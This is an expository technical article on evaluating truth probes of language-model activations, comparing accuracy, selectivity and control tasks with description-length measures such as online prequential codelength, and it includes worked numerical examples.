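# Description length and online coding as measures of how truth is encoded in language model activations

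## Truth probes and what their accuracy leaves open

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes a statement, and guesses whether the statement is true. Researchers build these probes because a model's written output doesn't reliably reflect the information inside it. They usually score a probe by its accuracy, the share of statements it labels correctly. Description-length probing is meant to address gaps in what accuracy measures, and it counts the bits needed to send the true/false labels to someone who already has the activations.

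### From a sentence to a labelled vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and these vectors are the model's activations. OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7B, two models used in early work on truth probes, each have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 vectors, and researchers normally choose one of them as the probe's input.

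*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) includes the sample statement "The city of Paris is in France." The researcher runs this sentence through the model, copies the vector at the last token in a chosen layer, and attaches the dataset's label, "true". "The city of Paris is in Poland." gives another vector, with the label "false". Repeating this for a few hundred or a few thousand statements produces a table of vectors $x_i$, each with $d$ entries, and labels $y_i$ equal to 1 or 0. *Truth is Universal* (2024) uses the same set-up. The probe is trained on this table while the language model stays frozen.

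The last token is the natural place to probe because these models process text from left to right, so only activations at the end can reflect the whole statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) checked this by copying single activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and measuring how far each copy moved the model towards answering "TRUE". Activations over the final word and the closing full stop had a marked effect. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop because activations over the final word sometimes varied mainly with the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or not. Researchers choose the layer by experiment, and accuracy tends to peak in the middle layers, as *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports for several models and datasets.

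### Where the true and false statements come from

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 statements on six topics: cities (1,458), companies (1,200), animals (1,008), chemical elements (930), inventions (876) and scientific facts (612). They generated the statements on the first five topics from a reference table. For example, the row for hydrogen gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in a value from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each, and dropped the 48 statements that either of two human annotators questioned.

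Marks and Tegmark built a family of small datasets with one template each to get cleaner material. Their city statements cover places with more than 500,000 people, and each city appears once with its real country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong country in proportion to how often it occurs in the true statements, so that an ending such as "China" doesn't help predict the label. A second dataset pairs Spanish words with right or random English translations. Two more contain 1,980 statements each comparing two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, one with "larger" and the other with "smaller". They also added negated versions with "not" (354 statements for the translations) and joined city statements with "and" or "or" (1,500 of each). For harder tests, they adapted older collections, including Azaria and Mitchell's statements about companies and a set of 31,960 factual-recall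 statements.

### Three kinds of probe

The linear probe is nearly always logistic regression. It computes one weighted sum of the activation's entries and squashes the result into a probability:

$$p(\text{true}\mid x) = \sigma(w\cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, $-\sum_i [\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,]$, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The weight vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe's output depends only on how far an activation lies along it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* subtracts the mean activation first and drops $b$, leaving only the direction to be learned.

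A mass-mean probe needs no optimisation. Its direction is $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, the mean activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones, and it predicts $p(\text{true}\mid x) = \sigma(\theta\cdot x)$. Marks and Tegmark proposed it because logistic regression can miss the direction that intuitively represents truth. If a second feature varies across the dataset and its direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weight vector $w$ to cancel the interference. The tilted $w$ classifies well but no longer points along the truth direction. The tilt does help on new data from the same dataset, so there they restore it by using $\sigma(\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within the two classes.

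A multilayer probe is a small neural network. It computes many weighted sums, passes each through a nonlinear function, and combines the results in further layers, so its boundary between true and false can bend. Azaria and Mitchell used one with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. With a 4,096-entry activation as input, the first hidden layer alone has more than a million weights.

In 2023, probes trained on five topics and tested on the sixth had an average accuracy at the best layer of 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. Accuracy varied widely by topic, and for LLaMA-2-7B it was 69% on chemical elements and 92% on cities. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, accuracy at the ordinary threshold fell to between 56% and 64%. Both models are now long outdated. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reported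 80% to 98% for linear probes on three newer models and four benchmarks. That test was easier in one respect, since the training and test statements came from the same dataset.

Researchers usually argue that truth is *linearly* encoded by comparing the scores of linear and multilayer probes. Aiersilan found the two within 0.01 of each other in every case on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. In plain accuracy, the multilayer probe led by as much as six points on the synthetic benchmark, so the linear probe ranked the items about as well but used a worse threshold to separate true from false. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, the multilayer probe did worse than logistic regression. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, take linear separation of true from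 false as established and use a one-layer toy model to show one way it could arise. But when a multilayer probe does no better than a linear one on a few hundred statements, it may have had too few of them to learn a more complicated rule.

### Why a high score is ambiguous

The first difficulty is that the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, if an activation recorded only which city and which country a sentence mentioned, a large probe with enough labelled examples could learn which cities are in which countries. It would then score well on truth even though the language model had never related the city to the country.

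Linear probes look safe from this, but activations are so long that they are not. The relevant result is Cover's theorem from 1965. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, in general position (roughly, with no accidental alignments). The number of true/false labellings that a single flat boundary can reproduce exactly is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

This count equals $2^N$, the number of all possible labellings, whenever $N$ is at most $d+1$. In ten dimensions the limit is therefore 11 points. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) uses this limit to argue that its ten-dimensional probe could not have memorised 48 questions. The share of labellings that can be achieved stays close to one well beyond the limit. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a flat boundary in 1,000 dimensions separates virtually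 any labelling of up to 2,000 points. This is slightly generous at the upper end, since the share is about 99% at 1,900 points but about half at 2,000.

Truth datasets typically have far fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. Aiersilan capped each benchmark at 400 items and trained on 70% of them, which gave at most 280 training points in 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. If those points are in general position, a linear probe could fit their labels perfectly even if the labels were random.

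Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar test on their multilayer probe. Its average training accuracy was 86.4% on the real labels and 62.5% on randomly shuffled labels. They concluded that the probe lacks the capacity to overfit the training data completely, which seems too strong. They trained for only five passes through the data, on at most 5,472 statements, and by Cover's count even a single flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions could reproduce nearly every labelling of that many points. Training might not find that boundary, though, and activations from near-identical sentences may lie very close together. The gap between the two accuracies does support the claim that real truth labels are easier to learn than shuffled ones within a fixed amount of training, which the accuracy on real labels alone would not have revealed.

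Accuracy on unseen statements still shows that the activations and the labels are related, because a probe that has fitted random labels does no better than chance on new examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on a three-way classification task scored between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones, almost exactly chance. But when dimensions outnumber statements, many different directions fit the training set perfectly, and the details of the training procedure determine which one the probe learns. Held-out accuracy also does not measure how many labelled statements the probe needed to reach it.

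A probe's accuracy can be high even when the activations contribute nothing. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on only the wording of Marks and Tegmark's statements, represented as counts of short runs of letters and words, with no language model involved. Their accuracy was 0.99 and 0.97 on the two number datasets. These statements compare two numbers, and a weighted sum can make that comparison by adding points for a large first number and subtracting them for a large second one. On most of the other datasets, classifiers using wording alone stayed near chance. They were also at chance (0.49) when trained on the number statements and tested on the Spanish translation statements, where Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97. That 0.97 is much stronger evidence that the activations contribute something than a 0.97 on the number statements would be, but the raw accuracies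 don't show this difference.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's answer was to measure how well the same probe does when there is nothing meaningful to find. They worked on part-of-speech tagging, that is, labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on, with activations from an older language model called ELMo. Their *control task* gives every distinct word a random tag and keeps it fixed, so that "cat" might receive tag 17 wherever it occurs. No grammatical regularity leads to that tag. A probe can get it right only by recognising the word and remembering the arbitrary assignment. The *selectivity* of a probe is then

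$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Tagging accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy. The control column shows that the large multilayer probe can memorise almost any set of tags, so its accuracy of 97.3 is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The linear probe's 97.2 is better evidence, although its 71.2 on random tags shows a lot of memorising for a linear probe.

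Hewitt and Liang's control task has to be adapted for truth probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes a control task simply as random labels on inputs, but Hewitt and Liang assigned random tags to words, which recur in the test set. Statements mostly do not recur. If the labels are shuffled statement by statement, every probe, large or small, drops to 50% accuracy on unseen statements. Its selectivity is then just its accuracy on the real labels minus 50 percentage points, which can't be used to distinguish a flexible probe from a simple one. As *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, this kind of shuffle tests whether held-out performance depends on the match between activations and labels, and not merely on label balance or the fitting procedure. A control in the original sense needs a unit that appears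 in both the training and test sets. In the city data, one could give each city a random label, train on one of its two statements and test on the other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) makes a similar adaptation for a different problem, with one control that gives a fixed random label to each activation position in a chain of reasoning.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also disputes selectivity's assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random word tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Random tags are easy to learn when word identity is easy to recover from the representation, so control accuracy depends on the representation too. In Hewitt and Liang's own results,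 ELMo's first layer has higher tagging accuracy than the second (97.2 to 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4), which they think may be because word identity is more accessible in the first layer.

Selectivity also depends on the probe's size and training data. Hewitt and Liang could raise it by shrinking the hidden layer or, for tagging, by using fewer training sentences, since the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the arbitrary one. Both changes reveal a difference in the effort needed to learn the two tasks, which accuracy after full training hides. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring that effort directly and combining it with prediction quality in a single number, the codelength in bits of the labels given the activations. They tested this measure on parts of speech, not on truth, which leaves open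 whether codelength tells us more than accuracy does about whether truth is linearly encoded.

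## What it means to send truth labels cheaply

Codelength is the length of a message in an imagined exchange between two people. Alice has the activations for a set of statements and the truth label of each one. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Voita and Titov framed probing this way because any regular relation between activations and labels lets Alice send a shorter message than spelling out every label. Nobody builds the transmission system, since only the length of the message matters.

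### Turning probabilities into bits

Alice's bits arrive as one unbroken string. So that Bob can tell where each codeword ends, no codeword can be the beginning of another. For three symbols, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 work. Short codewords are scarce, because once one symbol has the codeword 0, all the others must start with 1. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* explains how this scarcity links codes to probabilities. A codeword of $L$ bits takes up a share $2^{-L}$ of the available space, and the shares of all the codewords can add up to at most one, so they behave like probabilities (here 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4). Conversely, for any set of probabilities, there is a code that uses $-\log_2 p$ bits, rounded up, for an outcome of probability $p$.

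For truth labels, the probabilities come from a probe. If Alice and Bob have agreed on a probe that gives label $y_i$ the probability $p(y_i\mid x_i)$, the Shannon code sends all $n$ labels in

$$L_p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

bits. When the probe gives "true" a probability of 0.9, sending "true" costs 0.152 bits and sending "false" costs 3.32. Fractions of a bit make sense here because Alice encodes the whole list as one message, and rounding adds at most one bit to the total.

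The formula is the cross-entropy loss with logarithms to base 2, so ordinary training of a logistic probe shortens the message for the training labels. Most software computes the loss with natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits, so an average loss of 0.325 is 0.469 bits per label.

The uniform code ignores the activations and gives every label the same probability. With two possible labels, it uses one bit per label, or $n$ bits for $n$ labels. Compression is the uniform codelength divided by the codelength achieved, so 1,000 labels sent in 250 bits have a compression of 4. Some papers, such as *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), invert the ratio, so lower numbers are better. The labels should be balanced. If 80% of the statements are true, Alice can send the labels at 0.722 bits each without looking at the activations, a compression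 of 1.39 that has nothing to do with the language model.

### Four probes with the same accuracy

The probes in this table are hypothetical. Each classifies 90% of a balanced set of statements correctly, and they differ only in the probability they assign to the label they predict.

| Probability given to the favoured answer | Accuracy | Bits per label | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 90% | 0.469 | 2.13 |
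| Always 99.9% | 90% | 0.998 | 1.002 |
| Always 99.99% | 90% | 1.329 | 0.75 |
| 100% on four fifths of the statements (all correct), 50% on the rest | 90% | 0.2 | 5 |

The 90% probe is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Its cost per label is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469.$$

With the 99.9% probe, a correct answer takes almost no bits, but a mistake takes 9.97, and one label in ten is a mistake. The average is 0.998 bits per label, so Alice saves almost nothing. At 99.99%, she would use fewer bits if she ignored the activations. Grünwald calls the general rule the information inequality: the code built from the true probabilities is the shortest on average. The 99.9% probe uses 0.529 bits more per label than the 90% probe because it states the wrong probabilities.

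The length of the code depends on more than calibration. The probe in the last row has the same accuracy as the 90% probe and is equally well calibrated, but its code for the labels is less than half as long because it assigns uncertain probabilities only to the statements it might get wrong.

Other scores also use a probe's probabilities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) evaluates truth probes by expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, and by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the label. The calibration error is zero for both the 90% probe and the probe in the last row, so it doesn't distinguish them. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.090 for the 90% probe and 0.100 for the 99.9% probe, so it barely distinguishes those two. A single mistake can add at most 1 to the sum of squares,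 but there is no limit to the number of bits it can add to the code length.

Truth probes can be overconfident. When a flat boundary separates the training statements perfectly, which is easy with fewer statements than dimensions, logistic regression can always lower its training loss by making the weights larger. This pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 unless the researcher penalises large weights or stops training early. Mass-mean probes have a related problem because their formula doesn't fit the size of $\theta\cdot x$ to the labels. Doubling every activation would quadruple $\theta\cdot x$, which would change the codelength but not the accuracy. A long code may therefore come from a good direction with a bad scale, so it's worth fitting the scale before concluding that the activations are uninformative.

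*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the accuracy and calibration of linear truth probes and direct queries on two very old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were trained on the final layer, and the queries read off the probability the model gave to each answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, GPT-J's probe was right 62.5% of the time and its queries 61.8%. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, the figures were 71.0% and 50.4%. The probes were well calibrated, while the queries were badly calibrated on both of these datasets and reasonably well calibrated on a third, made up of science questions. Liu and colleagues concluded that in many cases the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers.

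BoolQ is the closest real counterpart to the invented probes, because probing and querying the model gave nearly equal accuracy but very different calibration. The codelengths probably differ a good deal too, but Liu and colleagues did not compute them. The comparison was also uneven, because only the probes had labelled training examples. After GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on question-answer pairs, querying it was more accurate than probing it on two of the three datasets.

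A similar gap appears in newer reasoning models. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) fitted a logistic probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, and found that the probe was substantially better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. But using the probe's score to choose among several answers was hardly more accurate than majority voting.

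### Alice has to pay for the probe too

So far, the message length has not included the probe that Alice and Bob share. In practice, Alice trains the probe on the labels she wants to send, so its weights can encode those labels. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can typically fit even random labels on a training set like Aiersilan's, so if the weights weren't counted, Alice could send any 280 labels using almost no bits.

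Grünwald makes the same point about codes in general. Anyone who has already seen the data can design a code that sends it as the single digit 1. Alice and Bob rule this out by fixing their code before Alice sees the labels. If the labels come from tossing a fair coin, the probability that their code saves more than $k$ bits is at most $2^{-k}$, which for 20 bits is less than one in a million. A full codelength therefore controls for memorisation, provided it includes every choice Alice makes after seeing the labels. For example, picking the best of 32 layers should add 5 bits, since Alice has to tell Bob which one she used.

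The oldest way to charge for the model is the two-part code, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, as Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, recount. Alice first describes a hypothesis $H$ (here, a trained probe) and then uses it to describe the data $D$ (here, the labels):

$$L(D;H) = L(H) + L(D\mid H).$$

Grünwald illustrates the trade-off with curve fitting. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points passes through every point and leaves no errors to describe, but its coefficients take many bits. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors. A curve in between usually gives the shortest total description.

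A plain two-part code can't compress the labels for most truth probes. Even at one bit per weight, a direction in 4,096 dimensions takes 4,096 bits, while the uniform code sends all 280 labels in 280 bits. The number of bits needed for the weights is also somewhat arbitrary, because a hypothesis can be short under one code and long under another. For example, if Alice and Bob had agreed in advance to use the truth direction from Marks and Tegmark's city statements, Alice could send the labels for the Spanish translations without sending any weights.

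Voita and Titov use two codes that work better for probes with many weights. The variational code measures the bits needed for the weights by their distance from an agreed prior. In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks, and Bob trains each probe himself on the labels he already has. Alice doesn't have to send any weights, but the early labels take more bits because she encodes them with a poor probe or none at all. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) quantifies these extra bits as the difference between the online codelength and the labels' codelength under the final trained model. It proves that this difference is an upper bound on a form of description length for the model's parameters.

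### Mutual information and usable information

A short code shows that the activations help to predict the labels, so it is tempting to read codelength as the amount of information they contain. The standard measure of that amount is mutual information,

$$I(x;y) = H(y) - H(y\mid x).$$

The entropy $H(y)$ is the average number of bits per label that Alice needs if Bob knows only how common each label is. The conditional entropy $H(y\mid x)$ is what she needs if Bob also makes perfect use of the activations. No code beats perfect use on average, so if $L$ is the number of bits spent per label,

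$$H(y) - \mathbb{E}[L] \le I(x;y).$$

If the hypothetical 90% probe performs equally well on unseen statements, it saves 0.531 bits per label, so the activations must contain at least that much information about truth. The 99.9% probe establishes a minimum of only 0.002 bits, even with the same activations as input. The savings are only a lower bound on mutual information, so a long code doesn't show that the mutual information is low.

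Mutual information also assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In principle the messages reveal the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the cipher, but they are useless to anyone who can't break it. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the perfect predictor with the best member of a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$:

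$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the predictor gets no input. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this quantity is mutual information again. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear probes, it is the number of bits per label that the best linear probe saves. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of total information but little usable information. It also describes a conditional version, which measures what a representation adds beyond a known variable.

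Computation can't increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and the layers of a language model may do the same for information about truth. In the sentence "Paris is in Poland", the words "Paris" and "Poland" together determine whether the sentence is true, but a weighted sum over the words can't in general check whether a city and a country match. If a middle layer turns the mismatch into a shift along one direction, a linear probe can read it.

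Usable information measures how much the best probe in the family helps predict the labels, however hard that probe is to find. Codelength also counts the bits needed to learn the probe from $n$ labels. With thousands of labels per weight the difference is small, but with 280 labels and 4,096 weights it is very large. Xu and colleagues prove that a sample gives a reliable estimate of usable information when the family is simple enough for the sample size. Unrestricted linear probes are far too flexible for 280 labels, whereas a complete codelength for random labels would almost never be much shorter than the labels themselves.

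### If the text already contains the answer

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that with perfect probes, probing can teach us nothing about a model's representations. They had grammatical labels and an older language model, BERT, in mind. Applied to truth, the argument goes like this:

1. The purpose of a truth probe is to estimate the mutual information between activations and truth labels.
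2. A language model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text and nothing else.
3. Processing can't add information (the data-processing inequality), so the activations hold no more information about truth than the text does.
4. Different texts produce different activations, so the text is recoverable from them, and they hold no less information about truth than the text does.

The activations and the text therefore hold exactly the same amount of information about the labels. The model's weights contain facts about Paris that the sentence lacks, but these don't add to the mutual information, which measures how well someone could predict the labels if they already knew how labels depend on sentences, including the geography. That person would need the activations only to identify the input sentence.

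Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different texts produce different activations, and this assumption now has strong support. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for the last-token activations of standard text-generating models. Their proof holds with probability one for randomly initialised weights, and training preserves the property. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of activations from 100,000 real prompts and found no identical pairs. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's activations, but it needed the activations at every token. They left efficient recovery from the last token alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also describes the difficulty as one of computing the text efficiently, since only one input text fits the activations.

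In a dataset like the city statements, the sentence determines the label, so with balanced labels the mutual information between activations and labels is one bit per label, the maximum. By Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, this holds even for an untrained network with random weights. Mutual information therefore can't show that a trained model represents truth better than an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues also recommend always using the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate. The ideal truth probe would then reconstruct the sentence and check it against an atlas, scoring 100% on the city statements without revealing anything about the model.

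We can resolve this by rejecting the first premise. Codelength measures how easily a probe can extract truth from the activations, which the data-processing inequality doesn't limit. Pimentel and colleagues recommended that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously, and their experiments show why. They compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which are the same for a given word in every context. In theory, BERT's activations can't hold less information about a word's part of speech than fastText vectors do, because they also identify the word. But for Turkish, the best probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set, which is the kind of difficulty that codelength measures.

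Codelength also counts the atlas that a lookup probe needs. Alice must either send it to Bob or let him learn it from the labels, and he can't learn where Paris is from the labels for other cities. A lookup probe would therefore save few or no bits on cities Bob has not yet seen. If the activations already separate true from false along one direction, a modest number of labels may be enough for Bob to find that direction and use it on every later city.

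On this reply, codelength measures how well the activations suit a particular learner, rather than how much information about truth they contain. If someone scrambled the activations with a complicated but reversible function, their mutual information with the labels would stay the same, but the codelength could rise to that of the uniform code. If Bob started with an atlas, he could get short codes from the text alone. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes, an online codelength depends on the learning algorithm. A single codelength for truth labels therefore means little unless it is compared with others for the same labels and learner, such as those from an untrained network's activations or a plain encoding of the words. The learner is also the researcher's probe, not the language model, and as Liu and colleagues point out, a successful probe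 does not show that the model uses the feature the probe detects.

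## The online code, step by step

In the online code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on how to train probes, so Alice never has to describe a probe to Bob. Statisticians call this prequential coding ("prequential" is short for "predictive sequential"). Blier and Ollivier used it in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) to measure how much neural networks compress the labels of image datasets, retraining the network only at a few points. Voita and Titov applied this block version to probes.

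### The procedure

Before looking at any labels, Alice and Bob fix the form of the probe, the training algorithm, the random seed, the order of the statements and a list of block boundaries $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. Then they proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train a fresh probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. Alice encodes the next block with that probe's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his identical copy.
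4. They go back to step 2 with the longer list of labels, until none are left to send.

Voita and Titov's formula for the total adds up the cost of every label:

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{\theta_s}(y_j\mid x_j)}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels and $\theta_s$ denotes the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_s$ labels. Truth labels have $K=2$, so the first term is $t_1$ bits. Each later term is a probe's loss on labels outside its training set. A probe that only memorises its training labels therefore does not shorten the code for the next block.

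Their first boundary falls at 0.1% of the dataset. The share then doubles at each boundary up to 3.2%, and the remaining boundaries are at 6.25%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100%, so each block is about as long as everything before it. This schedule requires ten rounds of training. The classical prequential code retrains after every label, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* says that larger blocks are usually used to save computing time. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a forecasting model, saves more time by updating one probe continuously and mixing older examples into each new batch. A linear probe on a thousand statements trains so quickly that researchers working on truth don't need this shortcut.

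### Why Bob can rebuild the probe

Bob can get the same probe as Alice by running the same training steps, because he has all the inputs: the activations, the labels sent so far, the starting weights and the rule for updating them. Training often involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so Blier and Ollivier have the two parties agree on a random seed. They also require an explicit rule for when to stop training, and point out that Alice can first send settings such as the learning rate, which take few bits.

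The recipe must not use any labels that Bob lacks. The standard probes in Voita and Titov's experiments stop training when the loss on a separate development set no longer improves, so Bob can reproduce them only if he has the development labels too. Their part-of-speech data had 40,117 development labels and 950,028 training labels, so the extra information was relatively small. For a truth dataset of 1,000 statements, 200 development labels would give Bob a lot of extra information. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights avoids the problem because its loss has a single minimum. Alice and Bob can both train until they reach it, without a development set or a seed.

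Anything Bob can compute from the activations alone adds nothing to the code length. He has all $n$ activations from the start, so he can subtract their mean or reduce them to their main directions of variation before the first label arrives. In an ordinary held-out test, a careful researcher would keep the test activations out of these steps, but in the online code Bob can use all of them, as long as he and Alice fix the number of directions in advance.

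### An invented example

Suppose a dataset has 1,024 statements, half of them true, and the boundaries are 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. The losses in this table are invented.

| Statements | Labels used to train the probe | Bits per label | Bits for the block | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | none | 1.00 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 17–32 | 16 | 0.90 | 14.4 | 30.4 |
| 33–64 | 32 | 0.70 | 22.4 | 52.8 |
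| 65–128 | 64 | 0.50 | 32.0 | 84.8 |
| 129–256 | 128 | 0.35 | 44.8 | 129.6 |
| 257–512 | 256 | 0.25 | 64.0 | 193.6 |
| 513–1,024 | 512 | 0.20 | 102.4 | 296.0 |

The uniform code takes 1,024 bits, so the compression is 1,024/296, or 3.46. The last probe uses only 0.20 bits per label, which alone would give a compression of 5. The online code's total also includes the extra bits needed during learning, which is why Voita and Titov relate the code to the area under the learning curve.

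Compression also depends on the size of the dataset. If Alice had stopped after 512 statements, she would have sent 193.6 bits and achieved a compression of only 2.64 with the same activations and probes. Marks and Tegmark's datasets range from a few hundred statements to tens of thousands, so a researcher should cut them to the same size before comparing their compression.

After the last block arrives, Bob can train a final probe on all 1,024 labels, so the message gives him a probe as well as the labels. Voita and Titov attribute to the model all the bits beyond the final probe's total loss on the dataset. If that loss averaged 0.15 bits per label, the labels would account for 153.6 bits and the model for 142.4. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) also uses prequential coding to estimate how many bits it takes to describe a model.

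For truth probes, this split is sensitive to the penalty on the final probe's weights. With 4,096 weights and no penalty, the final probe can typically fit all 1,024 labels almost perfectly. Its loss on them is then close to zero, and nearly all 296 bits are attributed to the model. A stronger penalty would shift bits from the model to the labels without changing the message, so the total is safer to report than its two parts.

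### The first block and the spacing

Voita and Titov's schedule suits large datasets. In their part-of-speech data, 0.1% was about 950 labels, but with 1,000 statements it would leave the first probe with one training example. If that example were labeled "true", the best fit would predict "true" for every statement with probability 1, and encoding the first false statement would take infinitely many bits.

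Grünwald and Roos warn against this in general. In a prequential code for discrete data, one zero probability makes the whole product zero, however good the other predictions are. They recommend smoothing the estimate. For coin tosses, one can use

$$\frac{m_1 + \tfrac12}{m+1}$$

as the probability of heads after $m_1$ heads in $m$ tosses. After a single head this gives 3/4 instead of 1, and a tail takes 2 bits.

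A larger first block also helps. In a balanced dataset, the chance that 16 randomly chosen statements all have the same label is below one in 30,000, so the probe almost certainly has examples of both labels. Sixteen examples are still very few for a probe with thousands of weights.

Researchers with small datasets sometimes start much later. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used online codelength to evaluate explanations that mark the words behind a model's answer. Their labels record whether the answer came from a supplied passage or from the model's memory (or, with two passages, which one the model used), not whether it was true. The probe's inputs are the importance scores of the few highest-scoring words. They capped each dataset at 1,000 or 2,000 instances per type of context, depending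 on the length of the passages. Their probe, a two-layer network, trains on the first 10% of the data and then updates in batches of ten. They average the result over ten random reshuffles.

If Alice sends the first 10% of the labels uniformly, the compression can't exceed 10, even if every later prediction is perfect. In the invented example, sending the first 128 labels uniformly would lengthen the message from 296 to 339.2 bits and lower the compression to 3.02. If a researcher used those 128 labels for training but left them out of the count, the message would be 211.2 bits for the other 896 labels, a compression of 4.24. Both calculations use the same probes for the remaining blocks, so a reported compression is hard to interpret unless the researcher states how the first block was counted.

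The spacing of the later blocks matters less. While Alice sends statements 257 to 512, she keeps using a probe trained on 256 labels, although Bob soon has more. Retraining after every label would save some bits. If the loss falls steadily between boundaries, it would save at most 44.8 bits on the first 512 statements of the example, because no label would take fewer bits than the average label in the next block. The spacing has to be the same for every layer or model in a comparison.

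### Early probes that are too sure

The invented losses are realistic only if the early probes are reasonably well calibrated. A calibrated probe with 70% accuracy would have a loss of roughly 0.90 bits, and one with 80% accuracy would have a loss of about 0.70 bits. But 16 statements in 4,096 dimensions are almost always separable, so logistic regression without a penalty will be overconfident.

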